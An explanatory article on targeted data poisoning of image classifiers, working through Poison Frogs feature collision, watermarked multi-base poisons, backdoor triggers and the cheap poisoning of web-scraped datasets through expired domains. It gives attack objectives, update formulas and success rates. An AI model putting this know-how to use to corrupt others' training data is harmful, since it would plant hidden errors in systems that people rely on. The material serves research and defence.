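# Data poisoning of fine-tuned models and of models trained from scratch: from Poison Frogs to gradient matching

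## Poisoning, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. Some attackers try to lower the model's overall accuracy. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model give one particular photograph one particular wrong label while working normally on everything else.

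Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, gave the best-known early demonstration of targeted clean-label poisoning on deep neural networks. They altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that it still looked like a dog, and adding that one photograph to the training data made a classifier label a chosen image of a fish as a dog. The victim trained only the classifier's final layer and kept the rest from earlier training. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, reported the first successful attack of this kind on deep networks that the victim trained from random weights. An attacker can know less about the finished network beforehand in this second case, because the victim trains all of it.

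### How a classifier trains

An image classifier is a function $F(x;\theta)$ that takes an image $x$ (a list of pixel values) and returns a score for each class. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, and training is the search for good values of them. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error: it is large when the scores disagree with an image's label and small when they agree. Stochastic gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step it takes a random batch of training images, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little the opposite way:

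$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}(\theta_k)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. A training example affects the model only through the gradients it contributes. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that, with the usual loss functions, examples the model currently gets wrong contribute more to the update than examples it already gets right. An altered image that the model classifies easily therefore has little influence.

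A deep network computes its scores in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. All the layers before the last form the feature extractor $f$, which turns an image into a vector of features. In InceptionV3, one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, this vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer is linear and computes the scores as $Wf(x)+b$, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the space of feature vectors, even if it is complicated in the space of pixels. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the early layers of an image network as generic detectors of shapes, which is why people reuse them for new tasks instead of training a whole network each time.

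### Three ways to train, and what the attacker can know

In last-layer fine-tuning, the victim freezes a pretrained feature extractor $f$ and trains only $W$ and $b$ on new data. Many victims download the same few public extractors, so an attacker can often get the exact $f$ that the victim will use. The attacker can then compute the feature vector of any image in advance, because training moves only the flat boundary. This is the setting for feature collision, the method of Poison Frogs, which alters an image until its feature vector nearly equals that of the target image.

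End-to-end fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights, but the victim continues to train every layer. The attacker may still know the starting weights, but feature vectors computed with them match the victim's only at the first step. Training then changes the victim's feature vectors, and the altered images contribute to that change.

A victim who trains from scratch starts every layer at random values, so the victim's feature extractor does not yet exist when the attacker prepares the altered images. The attacker may know the architecture and have much of the same data, and can train a surrogate model to practise on. But the attacker cannot predict the victim's initial weights, the order of the batches or any random cropping or flipping of images, and this randomness means that two runs on identical data end with different parameters.

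Papers use "end-to-end training" in two senses. Shafahi and colleagues use it for training a network that starts from pretrained weights, while other papers use it for training from scratch. When a paper claims that an attack "works end to end", readers need to check whether the initial weights were pretrained.

Papers also classify attackers by what they know about the victim's model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither. In fine-tuning, white-box means that the attacker knows the pretrained weights. No attacker has quite that advantage when the victim trains from scratch, because there are no pretrained weights.

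### The attack

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the threat with a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can alter a small part of the training set. Human checkers look over the training images, notice nothing odd and label each one correctly. The victim trains the system, gets normal accuracy on held-out images and deploys it. The system works normally until it classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

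The image of that bag is the target, and its true class is the target class. The adversarial label is the wrong label that the attacker wants the target to receive, here "safe". The altered training images are the poisons. The attacker makes each poison from a clean base image, normally one that belongs to the adversarial label's class, so here the poisons are pictures of harmless bags, correctly labeled "safe". The attacker cannot alter the target when the system classifies it. In the more familiar evasion attack, the attacker alters the test image and does not interfere with training. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to reject a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages but can send mail that ends up in the filter's training data.

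One of the two limits on the attacker is the poison budget, the number or share of training images the attacker may alter. In the work of Geiping and colleagues, it is usually under 1%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, 1% is 500 images. The percentage alone is a poor measure of the attacker's power. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) kept the share at 1%, varied the size of the training set, and found that success rates changed with no consistent trend.

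The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any one pixel value, and is commonly set to 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers treat a small bound as a guarantee that an attack is clean-label, meaning that a human checker would still call the poisons' labels correct. This holds only if the bound is small enough. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced attacks that their inventors had called clean-label, and got an unrecognisable cat from one and a very noisy aeroplane from another. The first method penalised large changes but didn't cap them, and the second allowed changes of up to 25.5.

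### Why the constraints matter

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply put the target itself into the training set under the adversarial label and wait for the network to memorise it. Deep networks can fit almost any labelling of their training data, and Geiping and colleagues start from this fact when they explain their method.

An older experiment shows how easy poisoning can be, even when the victim trains from scratch. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues made five copies of a photograph of one person's face, added a little random noise to each, labelled them as somebody else and put them in a training set of around 600,000 images. They then trained DeepID, a face-recognition network, from random weights. In all ten repetitions, the network gave the wrong identity to the original photograph and to twenty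 new noisy copies of it. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training data.

So random initial weights do not in themselves protect a network. The attack becomes harder when the poisoned images must be correctly labelled. Training on a correctly labelled picture of a harmless bag teaches the network about harmless bags, and the attacker needs it to also change how the network classifies one specific image that belongs to another class and is not in the training set. That effect depends on the features the network uses, which the attacker cannot foresee when the network is trained from scratch.

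### The bilevel problem

The attacker's task has an exact statement. Let the training set have $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let the attacker alter the first $P$ of them by adding perturbations $\Delta_i$. Write $x_t$ for the target and $y_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial label. In the form that Geiping and colleagues use, for a single target, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t;\theta(\Delta)),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

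where $\mathcal{C}$ contains the perturbations that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ and leave every image after the $P$-th alone. In words: choose the poisons so that a model which has done its honest best on the poisoned training set gives the target the adversarial label. The problem is bilevel because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker picks $\Delta$, the victim's training turns it into parameters $\theta(\Delta)$, and only then does the attacker's loss have a value.

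For simple models such as support vector machines, researchers could solve the inner problem exactly and so tackle the outer one directly. This is not possible for deep networks, because changing one pixel of one poison alters the gradient at every step that uses the poison, and each altered step changes the starting point of the next. To find the best change, the attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run, which Huang and colleagues put at roughly 100,000 steps in their setting. The answer would hold only for that run, since the inner problem has many solutions and the one the victim reaches depends on the random start and the order of the batches. Against training from scratch, the attacker therefore wants poisons that do well on average across random starts and batch orders.

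The three training regimes differ in how much of this difficulty remains. With a frozen feature extractor the inner problem shrinks to

$$\min_{W,b} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(Wf(x_i+\Delta_i)+b,\; y_i\big)$$

which, with the usual cross-entropy loss, is ordinary logistic regression on fixed feature vectors. It is a convex problem, so the random start of the last layer matters little. A poison enters it only through the vector $f(x_i+\Delta_i)$, which the attacker can compute. Once the victim trains $f$ as well, both conveniences are gone.

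The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats poisoning in general as this bilevel problem, and methods that do not address it directly as heuristics for it. The practical attacks on deep networks all replace the problem with something easier. Feature collision requires only that the poison and target lie close together in the feature space of a known extractor. MetaPoison simulates a couple of training steps instead of a full run. Witches' Brew skips the simulation and aligns the poisons' gradient with that of the mislabelled target.

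### Which training sets an attacker can reach

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning datasets tend to be small, specific to one domain and well curated, so an outsider will struggle to insert poisons. The large datasets used to train models from scratch often come from automated web scraping. If poisoning worked only against fine-tuning, it would therefore work mainly where poisons are hardest to insert.

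They offer this as an observation, without measurements. Later work supports the part about scraped data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten datasets distributed as lists of image addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Some of the domains on those lists had expired, and anyone who buys such a domain can choose which images later users download from it. For $1,000 or less, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images, would have cost $60. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this scale at the time, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks they recommended.

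The same findings suggest that clean labels are less necessary for poisoning such data. Someone who buys a domain cannot edit the caption in the list, but can choose domains by their captions and then serve unrelated pictures. If nobody looks at the images, the attacker could place the target itself under a suitable caption, which is the easy attack again. Carlini and colleagues likewise remark that attacks on uncurated data do not need to be stealthy. Clean-label poisons matter most for collections that are large enough to draw on outside sources but still have people checking the labels.

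The part of the argument about fine-tuning sets is weaker. Goldblum and colleagues mention spam filters and chatbots, whose operators collect data directly from users, and a victim could well fine-tune on such data.

### Backdoors were never confined to fine-tuning

The targeted attack described so far is triggerless, meaning that it makes the model misclassify one chosen, unmodified image. A backdoor attack makes the model assign the adversarial label to any image that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch in a corner or a pair of glasses. The attacker must be able to add the trigger at test time but does not need to choose the image in advance.

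Early backdoor attacks put visible triggers and wrong labels into the training data, and did not need a frozen feature extractor. Gu and colleagues stamped a few bright pixels onto handwritten digits, changed the labels and trained a small network on them. The network mislabelled over 99% of stamped test digits, but the attacker ran the training and could adjust its settings. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker without this control, and reached a success rate of around 90% against DeepID trained from scratch, using 57 mislabelled faces with digitally added glasses.

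They also attacked a second network, VGG-Face, of which the victim retrained only the last layer. The purple sunglasses trigger needed more poisons there than on the first network, reaching 86% success with 115 and 93% with 230. A trigger of faint random noise needed fewer, and 11 were enough for near-perfect success. A frozen extractor can therefore make attacks with wrong labels harder or easier, depending on whether its features respond to the trigger.

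Correct labels make backdoors harder too. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) summarises the later literature as showing that clean-label backdoors generally need more poisons and succeed less often. Turner and colleagues tested a residual network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. With wrong labels, about 75 stamped images were enough for a very effective backdoor. When they stamped only images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, even 1,250 poisons raised success above 50% for just one of the ten classes. The network could recognise those images by their ordinary content, so training did little to make it rely on the stamp. Turner and colleagues therefore blurred or perturbed the images first, which made them hard to classify but left labels that a person would still agree with. With 75 perturbed poisons, success exceeded 50% for half the classes.

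By 2019, clean-label attacks could poison a deep network trained from scratch if the attacker could add a trigger to the test image. Huang and colleagues wrote a year later that nobody had yet demonstrated clean-label poisoning of such a network. They counted backdoors as a separate kind of attack, and their claim holds for clean-label attacks without a trigger.

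## Poison Frogs against a frozen feature extractor

Shafahi and colleagues got their best results against last-layer fine-tuning. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and weights but has not seen the victim's training images. This fits a victim who builds on a public network and keeps the new training images private, though a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper found the combination strange. Goldblum and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know which public network the victim chose can still prepare poisons against a collection of them.

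*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to reward models that score generated images. These models mostly rely on frozen or partly frozen image encoders such as CLIP.

### The objective

Let $x_t$ be the target, $x_b$ the base image and $f$ the frozen feature extractor. The attacker looks for a poison $x_p$ that solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

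The first term is the squared distance between the feature vectors of the poison and the target, and it is zero when the two vectors are equal. The second term is the squared distance between the pixels of the poison and those of the base image. If the base image is a dog, this term keeps the poison looking like a dog, so that a human checker labels it "dog". The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $\beta$ is large, the image hardly changes but its features stay far from the target's. Reducing $\beta$ brings the features closer, though the changes to the image may become visible.

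An image can satisfy both terms because images that look alike can have dissimilar feature vectors in a deep network. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the complexity and nonlinearity of $f$, and evasion attacks exploit the same weakness. Even before it trains on the finished poison, the clean model classifies the altered dog as a fish.

Shafahi and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with a perturbation bound of 2, much stricter than the usual 8 or 16. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time in the dog-and-fish experiment described below.

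### The two-step algorithm

The algorithm starts from the base image, $x_0 = x_b$, and alternates between two steps. The forward step moves the image's features towards the target's:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda\,\nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1})-f(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This is ordinary gradient descent with step size $\lambda$, except that the attacker holds the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels. The backward step then pulls the picture towards the base image:

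$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, x_b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

The result is a weighted average of the current picture and the base image. If $\lambda\beta = 0.01$, each backward step undoes about 1% of the accumulated change.

The backward formula comes from solving a small problem exactly. The attacker wants a picture that stays near $\hat{x}_i$ but also near $x_b$, and so minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-\hat{x}_i\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\lambda\beta}{2}\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

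Setting the derivative to zero gives $(x-\hat{x}_i) + \lambda\beta(x-x_b) = 0$, which rearranges to the formula above. This step is correct for a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\|x-x_b\|_2^2$, but Shafahi and colleagues print the objective with $\beta$ instead of $\beta/2$. The factor of two makes no practical difference because the attacker tunes $\beta$.

In the main experiment, the algorithm stopped after 1,000 rounds or when the feature vectors of the poison and the target were less than 3 units apart. Shafahi and colleagues took this threshold from the smallest distance between training images, so a poison that reached it was at least as close to the target as the closest two training images were to each other.

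### Why a collision relabels the target

If the collision is exact, so that $f(x_p)=f(x_t)$, then the last layer's scores satisfy

$$Wf(x_p)+b = Wf(x_t)+b$$

for every possible $W$ and $b$. The poison and the target get the same scores whatever the victim's optimiser, learning rate or random start. The victim's training set contains the poison with the label "dog". If training succeeds in classifying the poison as a dog, the last layer must also classify the target as a dog. The same reasoning would hold for a more complicated classifier on top of $f$, because it would receive identical inputs for the two images. It does depend on $f$ staying the same, which is no longer true when the victim retrains all the layers.

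The target is a test image, so no term in the victim's loss function directly penalizes misclassifying it. If the target were in the training set under its correct label, the last layer would have to give two labels to the feature vector that the poison and the target share, which is impossible.

Real poisons only come close to the target, so the attacker needs some room for error. With two classes, let $v$ be the "dog" weight vector minus the "fish" weight vector, and $c$ the corresponding difference in $b$. The model answers "dog" when $g(x) = v\cdot f(x)+c$ is positive. The target's value satisfies

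$$g(x_t) \;\geq\; g(x_p) - \|v\|\,\|f(x_p)-f(x_t)\|$$

so the target becomes a "dog" whenever

$$\|f(x_p)-f(x_t)\| < \frac{g(x_p)}{\|v\|}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the poison to the decision boundary after training. The condition is therefore that the poison must be closer to the target than to the boundary, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) state in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. They also prove a general result which implies that, with a single poison, only an exact collision guarantees success against every linear classifier that fits the poison.

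Zhu and colleagues use a two-dimensional linear classifier to illustrate that poisons can fail even when they lie close to the target. The two poisons in their example are closer to the target than any other training point is, yet the trained boundary passes between them and the target, which keeps its correct label. But a line in a plane can rotate in only one way, while the boundary in InceptionV3's 2,048-dimensional feature space can rotate in many more.

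### One poisoned image among dogs and fish

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a task from Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which used a frozen InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Shafahi and colleagues took 900 training images of each animal and removed from the test set any image that also appeared in the training set, because poisoning would have been trivial if the same picture could serve as both base and target. This left 1,099 test images, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish.

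Poison Frogs ran one trial for each of the 1,099 test images, trying to get a fish classified as a dog or a dog as a fish. For each trial, it made a single poison for that target from a base image in the test set, added it to the 1,800 clean training images, and trained the last layer from random weights for 100 epochs (full passes through the data). Every trial succeeded, and the poisoned models gave the wrong label with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at worst.

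A clean model with 99.5% accuracy misclassifies about five of the 1,099 images. If the trials included those images, a few of the attacks would have succeeded without any poison, but this hardly changes the result.

The choice of base image had little effect on whether the attack succeeded. Shafahi and colleagues could use the same dog picture against many different fish, although the algorithm needed fewer rounds with higher-resolution base images.

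Poison Frogs also measured how far the poison turned the decision boundary, by comparing the last layer's weight vector after clean training with the one after poisoned training. The average angle between them was 23 degrees, and most of the turn happened in the first epoch. This large turn reduced accuracy very little, probably because the training images vary very little along many of the 2,048 directions in feature space, so the boundary can tilt along those directions without crossing many other images. Koh and Liang noticed something similar in their own attack, which pushed a training image in a direction of low variance and made the model overfit there.

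### Whether the last layer can fit the poison

Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible when a victim fine-tunes only the last layer. They attribute their own perfect score to the small dataset, which had fewer training examples (1,801, counting the poison) than the last layer had trainable weights (2,048).

The training images' feature vectors form a matrix $\Phi$ with 1,801 rows and 2,048 columns. If the rows are linearly independent, then for any list of desired scores $s$ there is a weight vector $w$ with $\Phi w = s$. The last layer can therefore fit every label in the training set, including the label of a "dog" whose feature vector lies among those of the fish. Shafahi and colleagues state the condition as having no duplicate images, but linear independence is slightly stronger, since three different vectors can lie on one line.

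A reviewer asked for evidence that the layer fit all the training data. The appendix to the paper by Shafahi and colleagues reports that training loss was below $10^{-5}$ after 100 epochs and that the layer labeled every training image correctly in every experiment.

The guarantee no longer holds when there are more training images than weights. The boundary with the lowest average loss might then leave the poison on the wrong side, and the target would keep its correct label. Koh and Liang likewise expected attacks to become harder as the number of training examples grew.

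But the attack does not necessarily fail at that point. In a second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues added 900 pictures of cats, bringing the training set to 2,700 clean images in three classes. The attack succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets, and the model's accuracy on clean test images was 96.4%. They argue that the last layer could still fit everything because it now had 6,144 weights, 2,048 for each class. But each image constrains three scores, so comparing the number of weights with the number of images overstates what the layer can fit. Also, 2,700 feature vectors with 2,048 entries each cannot all be linearly independent. The layer fitted them anyway, presumably because the clean images were already easy to separate and only one label was out of place. Having more weights than examples is therefore enough for a perfect fit if the feature vectors are linearly independent,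 but the attack does not require it. The two experiments do not show how large a training set would have to be to stop the attack.

The victim must also train for long enough to fit the poison. In this sense the attack depends on overfitting, which another reviewer had asked about. Zhu and colleagues argue that a rational victim will usually overfit, since test accuracy often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off. In their own experiments they chose the victim's settings to make it overfit. A victim who stops early or penalises large weights might resist the poison better. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the attack could survive poor training settings, because the decision boundary turned mostly in the first epoch, but they infer this from one set of training runs. Feature collision also did worse when Schwarzschild and colleagues later tested it under standardised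 conditions.

### Earlier attacks on the same weakness

Koh and Liang had already poisoned the dog-and-fish classifier with a method based on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how a model would change if its training data changed slightly. For a training image $z$ and a target $z_t$ with its correct label, they computed how small changes to the pixels of $z$ would affect the loss on the target after training,

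$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_t,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. They then changed the pixels in the direction that raised the target's loss, retrained the last layer, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang could flip the model's prediction on 335 of those 591 (57%) by altering one training image per test image. Altering two raised this to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one of the predictions.

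Shafahi and colleagues compared their 100% success rate with Koh and Liang's 57%. One reviewer called the comparison "somewhat misleading" because the two attacks limited the changes to the images in different ways, but later accepted Shafahi and colleagues' reply. They also had a version with a bound of 2, which they describe as matching Koh and Liang's limit. But Koh and Liang describe a tighter limit, under which the altered image had to have the same 8-bit representation as the original, so no pixel value could change by a full level. Saving such an image as an 8-bit file would erase the alteration, so the attack would work only if the attacker could supply pixel values at higher precision.

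The attackers also had different access. Koh and Liang altered an image the victim already had, using the rest of the training set to calculate the change. Shafahi and colleagues added a new image and needed only the network, the target and a base image. This makes feature collision the more practical attack, but the gap between 57% and 100% does not measure how much better the method is.

The two methods exploit the same property of the frozen network. Koh and Liang found that their alterations moved images by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixel space, but by about the full average distance in InceptionV3's feature space. Rosser and colleagues (2026) have since used influence functions in an attack called Infusion, although *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes its reliable effects as confined to vision.

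Stingray, published by Suciu and colleagues in 2018, uses a method closer to that of Poison Frogs. It also uses images that resemble a harmless base image in their pixels and the target in their features, and the same reviewer considered the two attacks conceptually very similar. But in Stingray's tests, poisons made up at least 12.5% of every training batch, whereas Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison in a training set of 1,801 images and did not control how the batches were composed.

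MetaPoison, like feature collision, can do this with one image. Huang and colleagues later tested it on the dog-and-fish task, using a smaller pretrained network and training only its last layer. One poisoned dog image was enough for each of the first ten fish they targeted, and accuracy was 82% both before and after poisoning.

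## Poison Frogs when every layer is retrained

A feature collision makes the model misclassify the target because the poison and the target still have nearly the same feature vector when training ends, which a frozen feature extractor guarantees. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked a model whose layers were all still being trained, a single poison failed. Using about 50 poisons, each containing a faint copy of the target, they succeeded only 53% to 70% of the time.

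What they call "end-to-end training" is end-to-end fine-tuning, and they did not try the attack on a victim who trains from scratch.

### The victim network

The victim model is a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, then two fully connected layers, then a last layer that scores the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The feature vector is the 192 numbers that the second-to-last layer outputs. Shafahi and colleagues chose a small network because they had to retrain it hundreds of times to measure success rates.

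Poison Frogs first trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, until the network correctly classified every training image and 74.5% of the test images. Poison Frogs then added the poisons and trained all the layers for 10 more epochs in batches of 128 images, using Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate was $1.85\times10^{-5}$, the small rate at which the earlier training ended.

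Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this is not transfer learning in the usual sense, because the victim retrains on the same data as before with poisons inserted. In effect, the attacker can alter the training set only for the last few epochs.

Starting from a trained network probably helps the attacker. The network already fits all the clean images, so they contribute only small gradients, and the poisons are almost the only training images it gets wrong. A network trained from scratch gets most images wrong at first, and the poisons are a tiny share of them.

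### A single poison

For the first test, Shafahi and colleagues used an airplane as the target image and a frog as the base. They ran the two-step algorithm for 12,000 rounds with $\beta = 0.1$. As intended, the poison's features in the clean network overlapped the target's, among those of other airplanes.

They then retrained the network with the poison in the training set and plotted the features again in two dimensions. One axis runs from the centre of the airplanes to the centre of the frogs, and the other captures whatever else separates the two classes at the decision boundary. After retraining, the poison's features were back among the frogs, and the boundary had hardly moved. The target's features were still among the airplanes, and the network still classified it as an airplane.

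Shafahi and colleagues explain that a frog can have an airplane's features only because the filters in the early layers are imperfect. When the victim trains on that frog with the label "frog", training corrects the imperfection, and the poison's features become those of a frog again. The attacker's optimisation and the victim's training therefore work against each other. Shafahi and colleagues compare the process to adversarial training, a defence in which the victim deliberately trains on altered images with correct labels so that such alterations stop working.

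The plot supports most of this explanation. The network learned to classify the poison correctly with almost the same boundary as before, so the poison's features must have moved, which requires a change in some layer before the last. But it is only an inference that the correction happens in the early layers, because four layers with trainable weights come before the last one and a plot of the final features can't show which of them changed.

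The nearly unmoved boundary is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two experiments used different training settings. With a frozen extractor, the poison turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average, but here the boundary turned by a fraction of a degree. Shafahi and colleagues found this odd and concluded that poisoning works by a fundamentally different mechanism in the two cases. But in the frozen experiment, they trained the last layer from random weights for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, more than 500 times the rate used here. Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, and ten epochs of CIFAR-10 are about 3,900 steps, so each weight in the AlexNet could move by roughly 0.07 at most. The last layer has only 1,920 weights, apart from its bias terms, while the second convolutional layer alone has 102,400. Small changes to that many weights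 can add up to a large change in the features. The boundary might turn further if the victim retrained the network with larger steps.

### A network with two pixels

A very small example shows how training can separate a poison from a target that had identical features. Suppose an image has two pixel values and the extractor computes a single feature,

$$f(x) = w\cdot x, \qquad w=(1,1)$$

The last layer classifies an input $x$ as "airplane" when $f(x)$ is positive and "frog" when it is negative. The target $t=(2,0)$ and the poison $p=(0,2)$ both have a feature value of 2, so they collide exactly and the network classifies both as airplanes.

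If the victim froze $w$ and retrained only the last layer, the boundary would have to move above 2 for the model to classify the poison as a frog. The model would then classify the target as a frog too.

Now hold the last layer in place and train $w$ instead. The poison's label is "frog", so training has to lower $f(p)$. The gradient of $w\cdot p$ with respect to $w$ is $p$, so gradient descent moves $w$ along $-p$:

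$$w_{\text{new}} = w - s\,p = (1,\; 1-2s)$$

Suppose training continues until $f(p)=-1$, safely on the frog side. This takes $s=0.75$ and gives $w=(1,-0.5)$. The target's feature is still $1\cdot 2 + (-0.5)\cdot 0 = 2$, because training corrected the poison by changing only the weight on the second pixel, which is zero in the target.

For any poison $p$ in this kind of network, the target's feature changes by

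$$\frac{p\cdot t}{p\cdot p}$$

times as much as the poison's feature. The ratio depends on how far the two images overlap in their pixels. Having equal features at the start does not enter into it. Here the overlap is zero, so the attacker gains nothing from the collision.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) contains a general result of this kind for linear extractors like this one. Fine-tuning changes features in the directions that the training images span and leaves features in perpendicular directions unchanged. In a real training set, the clean images almost certainly span every direction in pixel space, so training can affect the features of any target. But many of those clean images are airplanes, and training on them tends to keep the target classified as an airplane.

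### Watermarks and many bases

The repair gives the poison and the target something in common that training can't easily remove. Before running the two-step algorithm, Shafahi and colleagues blend a transparent copy of the target into the base image:

$$x_b \leftarrow \gamma\, x_t + (1-\gamma)\,x_b$$

Poison Frogs calls the copy a watermark, and $\gamma$ is its opacity, usually 30%. Chen and colleagues had already blended patterns into training images to create backdoors. Unlike a backdoor attack, Poison Frogs does not alter the target image.

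In the two-pixel network, a 30% watermark turns the poison into

$$p' = 0.3\,t + 0.7\,p = (0.6,\;1.4)$$

Its feature is still 2, so it still collides with the target. But now $p'\cdot t = 1.2$ and $p'\cdot p' = 2.32$, so the target's feature moves about 0.52 times as far as the poison's. Training again lowers the poison's feature from 2 to $-1$, a drop of 3, and the target's feature falls by about 1.55, to roughly 0.45. The target is much nearer the boundary but is still classified as an airplane. It would cross only if training pushed the poison's feature below about $-1.87$ or the attacker raised the opacity above about 36%.

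A second base image achieves the same without a stronger watermark. With a third pixel, let $w=(1,1,1)$ and $t=(2,0,0)$, and let the two frogs be $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$. With 30% watermarks, the poisons are $(0.6,1.4,0)$ and $(0.6,0,1.4)$, and both have a feature of 2. Training moves $w$ against their sum until both features are $-1$. The weights are then about $(-0.34,-0.57,-0.57)$ and the target's feature is about $-0.69$, so the network now classifies the target as a frog. The two poisons share only the target's pixel, so both lower that weight, while only one poison lowers each of the other two.

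Fifty copies of a single poison would not have this effect, because they would all reach $-1$ together and the target would stop at 0.45 as before. Without the watermark, frogs that share no pixels with the target would leave its feature at 2, no matter how many were used.

Shafahi and colleagues give a similar reason for using many different bases. To resist the attack, the network would have to learn features that separate the target from all the poisons while keeping the target in its own class. They argue that a network of moderate size can't do this when the bases are diverse enough. The toy network leaves out the clean images, so we can't use it to predict how many poisons an attack on a real network needs.

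### How often the repaired attack worked

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 and ran 30 trials at each setting, choosing targets and bases at random from the test set. They counted a trial as a success only if the model classified the target as the base class, so a bird classified as a cat when the poisons were dogs counted as a failure.

With 50 poisons and 30% watermarks, about 60% of the attacks made the network classify the target bird as a dog. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and was lower with 20% watermarks. When the targets were randomly chosen airplanes and the poisons were made from frogs, the rate was 53%. Fifty poisons are about 0.1% of the training set, so the attack still needs few images, although one was enough when the feature extractor was frozen.

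The attacker can succeed more often by choosing an easy target. Shafahi and colleagues took the 50 airplanes that the pretrained network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poisoned frogs, succeeding 70% of the time. They reason that such outliers lie far from the other images in their class, so a network can change their labels without misclassifying much else. Many of them are also already close to the decision boundary.

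The samples are small, and a success rate of 60% over 30 trials has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the 53% also comes from 30 trials, as the description of the experiments suggests, the 17-point advantage of outliers is about one and a half times its standard error. An advantage is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The plots show that when the attack worked, the target's features moved from the airplanes to the frogs along with the poisons. Even in these runs with 50 poisons, where the boundary's angle was measured, the boundary turned by only fractions of a degree. The toy network behaves the same way, although its last layer is fixed by assumption.

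### Whether watermarked poisons are clean-label

A 30% watermark can change a pixel by up to 76 on a 0 to 255 scale, far more than the usual bounds of 8 or 16. Most pixels change by less, because the change depends on how much the two images differ at that point. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a person labelling CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, would often not recognise the watermark at 30% but would notice it at 50%. They concede that the frogs with airplane watermarks "do not always look clean", but the dogs with bird watermarks looked better.

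Shafahi and colleagues also base their case for stealth on the human checker, who might take the watermark for blur or clutter if they don't know the target and view the images one at a time. The same faint airplane would be easier to spot in 50 frog images viewed side by side. For larger images, Shafahi and colleagues suggest putting the target somewhere natural at a higher opacity, such as an airplane in the sky behind a frog. They also suggest that an attacker who wants a system to identify Bob as Alice could add Bob to group photographs in which Alice appears. They report no experiments on either idea.

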